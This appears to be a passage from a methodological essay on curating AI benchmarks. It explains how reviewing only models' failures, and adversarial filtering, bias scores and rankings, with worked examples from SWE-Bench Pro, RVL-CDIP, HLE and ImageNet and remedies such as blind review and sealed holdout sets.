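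Giving the tasks to skilled programmers who have never seen the repairs could help decide between the two. If none of them chose the name `get_annotation` for the pylint function without prompting, a model that used the name would probably have seen it before.

A corrected score depends heavily on which explanation the evaluator chooses. Vals AI's result for GPT-5.2 is 75.8%, or 379 of 500 tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose that those passes include the same 31 tasks and that all 31 are among the 82. An evaluator who drops all 82 as invalid gets 348 out of 418, or 83.3%. An evaluator who keeps all 500 tasks but counts the 31 passes as failures, on the grounds that they were memorised, gets 69.6%.

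### Flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

After this audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI first ran an automatic filter on all 731 tasks, using each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and only those received a deep review.

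Two groups reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times and could run the tests and inspect the code to check whether a missing detail could be inferred. A researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

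The engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis or any model's attempt, but every task they reviewed had already been flagged as suspect. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Either the filter was remarkably accurate or the reviewers expected to find faults. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by mixing in unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were.

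Those extra tasks would also have shown how many faults the filter missed. If 5% of the 445 unflagged tasks were broken, for example, the engineers' total would rise by about 22 tasks, from 34.1% to 37%.

Unlike the earlier audit, this one had a category for tests weak enough to accept an incomplete repair. This was the label the engineers chose most often on about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agents' review found about 30 (4.1%), the largest disagreement between the two groups. Reviewers may find it harder to agree on weak tests because they have to imagine a bad repair that would pass, whereas a test that is too strict has often already rejected a good repair.

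Some of the 249 broken tasks can still be passed. If none could, no model could score above 65.9%, but the best model reached 80.3%. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so tasks with weak tests shouldn't lower the highest possible score. Assuming all 69 of these tasks are among the 249, the other 180 have faults that might block a correct repair. If all 180 were impossible, the limit would be 75.4%. The best model passed about 36 more tasks than that limit allows, so some of the 180 must be passable, as with SWE-bench Verified.

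OpenAI sensibly did not publish corrected scores and instead withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Dropping the 180 tasks with other faults would probably raise most scores, while regrading incomplete repairs on the 69 tasks would lower them. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without checking the repairs that passed.

### Checking every page in RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and models have to sort them into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years inspecting every page, rather than starting from models' failures.

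The original dataset had no definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote some. The volunteers worked through batches of pages with the same label, not selected using any model's predictions, and recorded whether each page met the definition. The project lead reviewed every page that a volunteer rejected or was unsure about, along with a sample of the accepted ones. On a test of 1,500 pages, the volunteers' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure that allows for chance. Researchers usually describe that level of agreement as substantial.

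About 10.5% of the labels were wrong or inadequate. Roughly half of the pages with these labels fitted none of the 16 categories, and others fitted more than one. The rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

Larson and Leach did not rely on software that flags labels a model disagrees with, because a model trained on these labels learns the same mistakes. Their results for LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the image of a page, confirm this. The audit relabeled 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3 had predicted the old, wrong label for 75.8% of them (about 884 spurious passes) and the corrected label for only 15.7% (about 183 spurious failures).

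These figures let us calculate the effect a failure-only review would have had. The next table covers the 36,446 test pages left after removing those with no clear single label. Larson and Leach report the last two scores, and the first two are calculated from their figures.

| Treatment of the 1,166 mislabelled pages | LayoutLMv3's score |
|---|---|
| Keep the old labels | 96.5% |
| Correct only those that the model failed | 97.0% |
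| Remove all of them | 97.2% |
| Correct all of them | 94.6% |

A reviewer who checked only LayoutLMv3's failures would have raised a score that was already too high. Even if every correction was right, the score would have ended up 2.4 points higher than if all the labels had been corrected. Removing the mislabelled pages gives a still higher score, although the reviewer has found all of them, because the model was right about so few of them.

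The problem is probably less severe for most tests of language models. LayoutLMv3 was trained on 320,000 pages with the same kinds of labelling mistake, so it could easily have learned them. A language model would repeat a benchmark's mistakes this often only if it had seen the answer key or tended to make the same errors as the person who wrote it.

The corrected labels are also disputable. Larson and Leach say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and they based their definitions on what they found in the collection. A model that follows the old labels may be following a different convention rather than misreading the page.

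The audit also looked for faults other than wrong labels that inflate scores. About 35% of the test pages had a near-copy among the training pages, and LayoutLMv3's score on the original labels fell from 94.8% to 93.0% when the researchers left out those test pages. Most pages also carried identification codes from the lawsuits, which gave models clues to the category. Erasing the codes from the full test set reduced the score to 92.7%.

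Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed the near-copies from the test set, erased the codes, and retrained LayoutLMv3 on the corrected pages. Its score rose from 94.8% to 96.5%, so a thorough audit can raise a score even when the auditors are looking for reasons to lower it.

Checking all 400,000 pages may not have been necessary to estimate the error rate. An earlier study by the same group checked a random sample of 16,000 training pages and found that 8.1% had wrong labels, not counting pages that fitted several categories. The equivalent figure from the full check was 9.0%. However, the sample could not supply corrected labels for the whole test set.

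### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Most benchmarks are much smaller than RVL-CDIP, so maintainers can check and repair every task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using automated checks and a language model as a judge. They looked for tests that check too little and for instructions and software that had become faulty. The audit led to the 28 repairs of May 2026, which produced Terminal-Bench 2.1.

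The problems the Terminal-Bench team lists include tight resource limits, changes in outside software, and instructions that didn't match the tests. The first two mainly cause false failures. Mismatched instructions can cause false failures if the tests require too much, or false passes if they require too little.

The rise in scores after the repairs is therefore unsurprising. It is better evidence that some failures were spurious than a rise from regrading old attempts would be, because agents had to attempt the repaired tasks again. Buchanan and colleagues also estimate that 28.8% of the text agents generated in failed attempts at the changed tasks was for work that proved solvable after the repairs.

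Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 has now been solved by at least one agent, so none appears to be impossible. Some tests may still be too weak, since agents would solve those tasks too. The leading score in September 2026 was 87.4%, for GPT-6 Astra.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team decided whether each reported problem was real before changing anything, and published those decisions along with the repairs. Users probably report a task more often when their agent has failed it, so the reports may be one-sided. Publishing the rejected reports at least lets outsiders check whether the team applied the same standard to every report.

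## Unequal effects on different models

Curation can change which of two models scores higher, because one model may have passed items that the other failed. Suppose models A and B each pass 780 of 1,000 items. A reviewer checks A's failures and removes 40 of those items as faulty, 20 of which B had passed. A now passes 780 of 960 items, or 81.3%, and B passes 760 of 960, or 79.2%. The review has turned a tie into a gap of 2.1 points.

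All 40 items may have been faulty, but the comparison is still unfair because nobody looked for faulty items that B failed and A passed. Suppose there are also 20 of those. Dropping them removes 20 of A's passes and none of B's, so both models pass 760 of the remaining 940 items, or 80.9%, and are tied again.

Correcting the answer keys can create a larger gap than removing the items. If A's answers to all 40 were right, A rises to 820 passes. B loses the 20 passes that matched a wrong key and gains at most 20 from the items it had failed, so it ends with at most 780, at least 4 points behind A.

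The size of the effect depends on how often the two models fail the same items. If B had failed all 40 items in the example, the models would still have tied. Similarly, METR's comparison with GPT-5 still held when METR left out seven faulty tasks.

### Pooling failures across models

A reviewer can reduce A's advantage by checking every item that any of several models failed, as the MIT researchers did for their platinum benchmarks. In the example, the reviewer would then also check the 20 faulty items that only B failed.

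Pooling the failures of several models also reveals more of the wrong keys. Suppose that when a key is wrong, each model still gives the key's answer four times out of five, independently of the others. One model's failures would reveal 20% of the wrong keys, and ten models' failures would reveal 89%. Real models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, so pooling ten of them will reveal fewer. Ten versions of one company's model may reveal few more wrong keys than one version would.

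The review doesn't catch a wrong key if every pooled model gave the same wrong answer. These errors raise all the pooled models' scores equally, so they don't affect comparisons within the pool, but they can put a model outside it at a disadvantage. If ten such items remain in a benchmark of 1,000, a new model that answers all ten correctly is marked wrong on each and loses one percentage point relative to the pooled models. This is most likely to happen to models released after the review, which may answer correctly where the key is wrong.

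Checking every item that any model failed can be a lot of work, so some reviewers check only the items that nearly all models failed. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning built from exam questions, reports a manual check of the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two questions with wrong answer keys in a high-school exam and none in the two other exams with multiple-choice questions.

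Reviewing only the items that every model failed is fair to the models but misses many wrong answer keys. Removing one of these items can't change the models' ranking, because each model keeps all its passes and the total number of items falls equally for all of them. However, the reviewer never sees an item with a wrong key if two of the models happened to give the same wrong answer.

After 21 models had answered the 380 multiple-choice questions in *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Reviewing the second group could reveal wrong answer keys that every model matched. But the experts did not review the other 340 questions, which include most of the questions on which the models disagree. A wrong key on one of those questions can put one model ahead of another.

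### Rankings after corrections

In an influential early study, Northcutt and colleagues examined how label errors affect rankings. For each dataset, a single model flagged doubtful labels, and human workers then checked them. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that model was ResNet-50, and the workers agreed on a different label from the published one in 1,428 cases.

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models on ImageNet. Correcting the label errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 corrected images alone, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

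This reversal is partly arithmetic, because a prediction can't match both the wrong label and the right one, so a model that matches more of the wrong labels has fewer chances to be right. The researchers suggest that large models match more of them because they may learn systematic labelling mistakes more easily, and because developers may have chosen these models' designs by how well they scored on the original labels.

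The method of finding the errors may also have contributed. The corrected images are ones for which ResNet-50 predicted a different label from the published one, and people accepted its prediction. ResNet-50 and similar models should therefore do unusually well on them. ResNet-50 did rise from 20th to second, and the model that came first was a smaller ResNet. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of model size. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the small model VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19 on the corrected images. Both belong to the same family as the model used to find those errors, so similarity to that model is a weaker explanation for the smaller one's advantage.

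The flagging also missed many wrong labels. Experts who checked 1,000 unflagged images judged 16% of the labels wrong, mostly because more than one label fitted the picture. Nobody knows how the 34 models would rank if all the missed errors were corrected too.

In newer results for language models, rankings are again stable overall, with larger changes on the corrected items. *HLE-Verified* compares models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) before and after experts revised its faulty questions and answers. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer the experts changed.

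| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
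| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

On the full set, no model overtakes another, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed items, GPT-5.2 moves from third to first. The reviewers used answers from several models as evidence when judging and repairing items. Human experts made the final decisions in *HLE-Verified*, but models similar to those consulted may still have gained a little more than the others.

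Errors by an AI judge can have similar effects. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether image generators get facts about the world right, reports an audit of five models in which people corrected the judge's mistakes. The leading model stayed first and no model moved by more than one place. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but any move of one place means two neighbouring models swapped.

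Rankings can change even when every answer in the key is correct. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly built test sets of 1,000 items using four different sampling rules, and found that the choice of rule could reverse the order of two models even when the overall leaderboard stayed much the same. A reviewer who removes items after reading one model's failures also changes the mix of items, in a direction that favors that model.

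### Keeping the items that a model fails

In adversarial filtering, the builder does the reverse and keeps the items that a model failed. That model therefore scores zero on the remaining items, at least on the attempts used to choose them.

A model's score of zero on the items selected because it failed them understates what it can do. Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 candidate items, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time, for an expected score of 70%. The builder runs it once and keeps the 300 or so items it fails. About 100 of those are items it solves half the time, so on a fresh attempt it will pass about 50 of the 300, or 17%, without having improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the failures that led to the selection were due to bad luck, which tends not to repeat.

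Strong models are inconsistent enough for this bias to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on prompts that people find easy. The top five passed 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and groups of four related prompts. A benchmark builder who ran one of these models once and kept its failures would collect many items that the model usually gets right.

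The recovery appears on a real benchmark, HLE. Contributors tested each question on leading models before submitting it. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model answered it correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that four of the models used in this test later scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished set. It attributes these correct answers to randomness in the models' output and warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

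Other models can lose points too, and they tend to lose more the more they resemble the filtering model. Suppose two other models each solve 700 of the 1,000 candidate items. One is closely related to the filtering model and fails mostly the same items, so it solves only 100 of the 300 items that were kept. The other has unrelated strengths and solves 210 of the 300, the same 70% rate as on the full set.

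| Model | All 1,000 candidates | The 300 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering model, fresh attempt | 70% | 17% |
| Close relative | 70% | 33% |
| Unrelated model | 70% | 70% |

The three models are equally good at the original task, but the filtered benchmark makes them look far apart in ability. The last row is an extreme case, because some of the same items are hard for most models.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 language models and four datasets. To filter the items, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of them, removed the items that enough of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. They then trained all 18 models separately and scored them on the remaining items.

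Stronger filtering models generally produced test sets that were harder for all models. But a model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the researchers had filtered the items with a version of that same model. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

Some of this instability may be noise. In one dataset, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. The scores were so close together that a few lucky answers could change a model's rank. On the two commonsense datasets, where filtering lowered scores less, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

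The same penalty appears when people write new questions to defeat a model instead of filtering old ones. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large. Most models later scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence weaker because few such datasets exist.

### Wrong keys among the survivors

Adversarial filtering also raises the proportion of items with wrong answer keys. A correct answer to such an item counts as a failure, so the filter keeps the item. This is also why reviewing only failures finds wrong keys so efficiently.

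Filtering with several models spreads the penalty more evenly, but it raises the share of wrong answer keys in the benchmark, because a sound item is dropped whenever any of the models solves it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong keys that no model matches, so all 50 survive filtering. If the builder filters with a single model that also fails 190 sound items, wrong keys make up 50 of the 240 survivors, or 21%. If the builder keeps only items that several models all fail, and just 50 sound items qualify, half of the survivors have wrong keys.

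Phang and colleagues had five people's labels for each item in two of their datasets, and those people agreed less on the items that survived stronger filters. The researchers could not tell whether the surviving items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

HLE used a filter of this kind, letting contributors submit only questions that the models failed. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, giving contributors a large incentive to pass it. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. Human reviewers then cut these to the final set, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

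A later audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that published research contradicted about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In their own audit, HLE's builders estimated expert disagreement at about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert counts as disagreement. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set.

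*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had wrong or physically impossible answers. It also describes a question with more than one defensible answer, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress. The answer key assumes a limit of ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that used one million would fail, and the question would pass the filter.

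The audits used different standards and covered different subjects, so their error rates don't have to match. The filter also doesn't explain all the errors, since difficult questions are harder for their writers to answer too. But models scored much higher on the items changed in HLE-Verified, which suggests that errors in the benchmark caused many of the original "failures".

According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, HLE's builders removed errors confirmed through a public reporting programme before finalising the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025. They later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

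### Choosing hard items without using mistakes

*CoverBench* tests whether a model can tell if a claim follows from a long document or table. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) wanted difficult examples, but they avoided adversarial filtering because they expected every source dataset to contain some labelling errors. They concluded that "we cannot select examples of model mistakes deliberately".

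They reduced about 7,000 examples to 733 in two other ways. They showed two models each claim without its document and selected the examples both models got wrong. Nobody can properly check a claim without the document, so a wrong answer is mostly a failed guess and gives little reason to suspect the label. They also selected examples on which the models disagreed, which didn't require looking at the labels.

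The resulting set was only modestly harder than a random one, with scores 3 to 7 points lower. Wrong answer keys could also still have introduced errors at an earlier stage. For five of the nine source datasets, the builders created false claims from models' answers that differed from the key. If the key was wrong and the model was right, they labeled a true claim false. The builders checked ten random examples from each dataset and found at most one wrong label in each, but a sample of ten will often contain no wrong labels even when 10% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

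Jacovi and colleagues mark the scores of the four models they used to build their benchmark as unreliable. One of these, GPT-4o, scored 66.5, compared with 68.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but some of the benchmark's false claims came from GPT-4o's own mistakes. This small gap therefore doesn't show which model is better.

### When rankings survive filtering

Defenders of adversarial filtering argue that a benchmark stops being informative once every strong model does well on it. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU when work on HLE began. On HLE, later models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored 7.8% and 25.3%, which left plenty of room to tell them apart. Phang and colleagues also consider the approach viable if builders test a wide range of models and don't judge a benchmark's difficulty by the filtering model's score. They suggest that combining several filtering models might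 make rankings more stable, though it would cost more and still favour items that people disagree about.

A gentler method removes items that are too easy for all the models. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that drops most of the questions that seven strong models from different organisations all answer correctly and confidently. It also drops near-duplicates and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone. The filter removed 69% of the science question set ARC, 43% of MMLU and 34% of CommonsenseQA.

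Rankings of 29 models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three datasets. This is expected, because if every model passed the removed items, each loses the same number of passes. The order can change only for models that had failed some of the "easy" items. On ARC, Gemma-7b overtook Qwen-7B-Chat near the bottom of the table, and neither was among the seven models used for filtering.

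*MMGist* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. It cut 23,250 items to 7,262 by removing questions that models could answer with little use of the picture and questions that had become too easy. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the top three stayed in order and 21 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. The gap between the five best and five worst models widened from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

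Filtering a benchmark can widen the gap between two models without giving better evidence that one is stronger. Suppose two models pass 95 and 93 of 100 items, and a filter removes 80 that both passed. Their scores become 15/20 and 13/20, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10. The scores still differ by only two items, and either could have a wrong answer key.

Removing easy items also raises the share of items with wrong keys, because seven models rarely all match a wrong key, so those items stay in. SMART's developers also tried to remove wrong keys, but the results were unsatisfactory, and they warn that the share of errors may rise. In the ImageNet study, the corrected images made up 2.9% of the test set, too few to change the overall ranking. When the researchers dropped correctly labelled images at random until that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when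 scored on the corrected labels. A filter that removed 69% of a benchmark but none of its wrong keys would raise their share from 2.9% to just over 9%.

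## Curation that does not depend on the score

Curators have to find wrong answer keys and faulty tests, and looking through a model's failures takes the least effort. They can still choose which items to change without relying on the results, but every way of doing so requires extra time, money or giving up some of the items.

### Blind review

In a blind review, reviewers judge each item from its question, answer key and tests, without knowing which models passed it. They follow exclusion rules that the curator wrote before running any model. A rule might remove an item if its reference solution fails in three clean runs, or if two of three reviewers independently name the same missing fact. Setting the rules in advance stops the curator from choosing a threshold after seeing which one gives the better score.

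Blind reviewers still make mistakes, but on passes and failures alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the model passed 780 and failed 220. If reviewers wrongly remove 10% of the items they check and check only the failures, they remove 22 and the score rises from 78.0% to 79.8%. If they check every item blind, they remove about 22 failures and 78 passes, and the score stays at 78.0% (702/900). Blinding doesn't prevent reviewers from removing hard items more often than easy ones, which would still raise the score.

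No set of rules covers every fault. Reviewers who find a new kind of fault should be free to add a rule for it, as long as they apply the rule to every item, including the ones they have already accepted.

There is good evidence that seeing a model's answer influences people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they moved people's labels closer to the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels instead of labels from unassisted people, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Deciding whether a vague question has a second reasonable answer is also a subjective task, so a reviewer who sees the model's answer could be influenced in the same way.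 A reviewer who is checking arithmetic is harder to sway.

An easier compromise is partial blinding, in which reviewers record a first judgment before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from what they say, used this order. The model's output still helped afterwards, sometimes pointing to examples that people had overlooked. The recorded first judgments also let a curator count how often reviewers changed their minds, and in which direction.

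Partial blinding protects reviewers' judgments from bias but doesn't protect the selection of items they review. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert later re-examined a subset that focused on disagreements. OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit had the same weakness because a filter had selected the tasks.

The main drawback of blinding is that reviewers often can't spot grading faults without seeing models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Stanford researchers, reports a check of the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, a public leaderboard. About 30 were invalid, and in roughly 28 of those the only problem was the grading. On one question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", a fault that a reviewer would have missed if they saw only the question and the answer key.

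Curators therefore need a second stage in which reviewers see a shuffled mix of passing and failing answers, without the marks or the models' names. Hiding the marks does little if reviewers can quickly work them out from the answer key, so reviewers should ideally judge each answer before seeing the key.

### Checking a sample of the passes

A benchmark curator can check every failure and a random sample of the passes, then scale up the findings from the sample to all the passes. The FDA similarly advises retesting some of the specimens on which two medical tests agree.

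In the 1,000-item example, the reviewer finds 40 spurious failures among the 220 failures, as before, and then checks 100 of the 780 passes. Twenty of the 780 are spurious, so the sample should contain two or three. If it contains x, the estimated number of right answers is

780 × (1 − x/100) + 40

This gives a score of 80.4% if the reviewer finds two spurious passes and 79.7% if the reviewer finds three. Both are closer to the true score of 80.0% than the 82.0% from reviewing only the failures.

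The estimate varies with which 100 passes the reviewer happens to draw. Its standard error is

0.78 × √(0.0256 × 0.9744 / 100) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, where 0.0256 is the share of passes that are spurious. This is about as large as the uncertainty from having only 1,000 questions, which is 1.3 points. The extra 100 checks increase the reviewer's work by 45%.

A sampled estimate is right on average but varies from sample to sample, while failure-only review is too high by the same amount every time. As a rule of thumb, sampling gives the smaller typical error when the sample is expected to contain more than one spurious pass. If only five of the 780 passes were spurious, failure-only review would be half a point too high and the sampled estimate would have a standard error of 0.6 points, so sampling would not help. But the curator can't know that there are only five without checking some passes.

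The rarer spurious passes are, the more passes the reviewer has to check to find any:

| Spurious passes among the 780 | Points they add to the score | Passes to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.0 | 28 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 108 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 201 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 351 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 741 |

Spurious passes are hardest to find when there are few of them, which is also when they do the least harm. A reviewer who checks 28 passes and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that spurious passes add less than 8 points to the score. But a clean sample of 100 doesn't show that there are none, because if there are 20, a sample of that size will miss them all about 6% of the time.

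A curator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by reviewing suspicious passes at a higher rate. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 80 of the 780 passes, including 15 of the 20 spurious ones. The curator checks all 80, plus a random 100 of the other 700. Each spurious pass in the random sample counts as seven, while each one among the flagged passes counts once. The standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 if all 180 passes were chosen at random. The random sample is essential because it is the only check on what the monitor missed.

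To compare several models, the curator can draw one random sample of items and check every model's answers to them. That way no model gets closer scrutiny than another.

Sampling can't make up for reviewers who miss faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. When Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample a second time, they found errors in about one problem in 20. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Either the earlier reviewers missed most of the faults, or the later audit counted much smaller ones.

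### Response patterns across many models

When many models have answered the same items, their results can point to faulty items before anyone reads them. The usual statistic is the item-total correlation, which measures whether models that pass an item also tend to do well on the whole benchmark. They normally do if the item is sound, so the correlation is positive. If the answer key is wrong, the best models may fail the item while weaker ones sometimes match the key by mistake, and the correlation falls to zero or below.

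*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU. Models' results on one question had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. For two other questions, the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them.

The Stanford researchers behind *Fantastic Bugs* derive the expected pattern from an assumption that most leaderboards already make, that a single average score sums up a model's ability. If it does, and if a model's results on different items are otherwise independent, its chance of passing an item must have the form

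1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. This chance rises with ability on every item. It follows that any two items should be positively correlated across models, and that each item should be positively correlated with the total score. An item that breaks this pattern deserves a closer look.

The researchers tried this on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the items by their average correlation with the other items, a measure similar to the item-total correlation, and had experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. On GSM8K, the expert also found 16 invalid questions that the MIT researchers had missed when they built their platinum version.

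The 84% is the highest result among the nine benchmarks, and it measures how often a flag was right, not what share of the faults the method found. On GSM8K, many of the first questions the method flagged were faulty, but the share of correct flags dropped quickly after that. None of the three statistics the researchers tried found every invalid question.

The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs results from many models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and few builders will have those results before they release a benchmark. Models also resemble each other more than human test-takers do, so 80 models provide less information than 80 people would.

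The method can sometimes catch spurious passes. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a question about how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts digitally. The grader accepted any answer that mentioned consulting a professional. With a grader like this, a model's chance of passing no longer depends on its ability, so the item stands out.

But the method can't flag an item that every model passes, because the results don't vary and so can't be correlated with anything. It also fails if stronger models are better at exploiting a lenient grader, since the item then looks like an excellent measure of ability. *BenchMarker* (2026) similarly found that multiple-choice questions with shortcuts or writing errors separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than other questions did, so a search for low correlations would tend to leave them in.

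*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* instead estimates each item's ceiling, the highest pass rate that even a very strong model could reach on it. An unusually low ceiling suggests that the answer key is wrong. This method, too, mainly finds items that good models fail. It is likely to miss an item that they all pass for the wrong reason, because that item has a high ceiling.

A valid item can also have a low correlation because it tests a less common skill. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that different items can systematically favour different models, which a single ability score can't capture. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that many such statistics work well only when their assumptions hold.

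A low correlation is therefore a reason to read an item but not to remove it. High-scoring models fail items with a negative correlation more often than low-scoring models do. Dropping all such items automatically would be outcome-dependent exclusion again, and it would raise the leading models' scores the most.

### Sealed sets

A curator can study models' failures on one part of the benchmark and score models on another part, called the sealed set. Nobody sees any model's results on the sealed set until the rules for curation and grading are fixed.

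Suppose the curator reads the model's results on 500 of the 1,000 items, repairs the grader and writes exclusion rules. Reviewers then apply those rules to the other 500 items without seeing the model's results, and the curator scores the model on them once. A failure in the first half can lead to a general rule, such as treating "$7.00" and "$7" as the same answer, but it can't lead the curator to make an exception for a particular item in the second half.

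Scoring only the sealed half makes the result less precise. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error rises from 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 items to 1.8 with 500. The sealed half may also contain items with unusual faults that no rule anticipates, and these items have to stay in the score.

Sealing half the items doesn't prevent bias if the curator reads only failures in the open half. Every change to the grader will then make it more lenient, and it may accept more wrong answers in the sealed half too. The curator should therefore check passes in the open half as well before settling the rules.

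ARC Prize (2025), a competition for programs that solve abstract puzzles, used two hidden sets of puzzles. The leaderboard showed scores on one set during the contest. The organisers planned to report the prize results once, on the other set, after entries closed.

Scoring only once matters because each score reveals some information about the held-out set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much this can distort a result. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip. The features were unrelated to the labels, so no program's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

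Their simulated analyst looked for features that happened to correlate with the label in the training set and kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out set. A classifier combining 500 of these features was right on over 63% of the held-out examples. The held-out set was no longer a fair test of the features because the analyst had used it to choose them. A curator who tries several grading rules on a sealed set and keeps the ones that raise the score makes the same mistake.

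Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only send questions to an algorithm, Thresholdout. For each question, the algorithm compares the results on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

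The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal a difference. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that a researcher who explores freely may produce many bad hypotheses, which would quickly make the holdout unusable.

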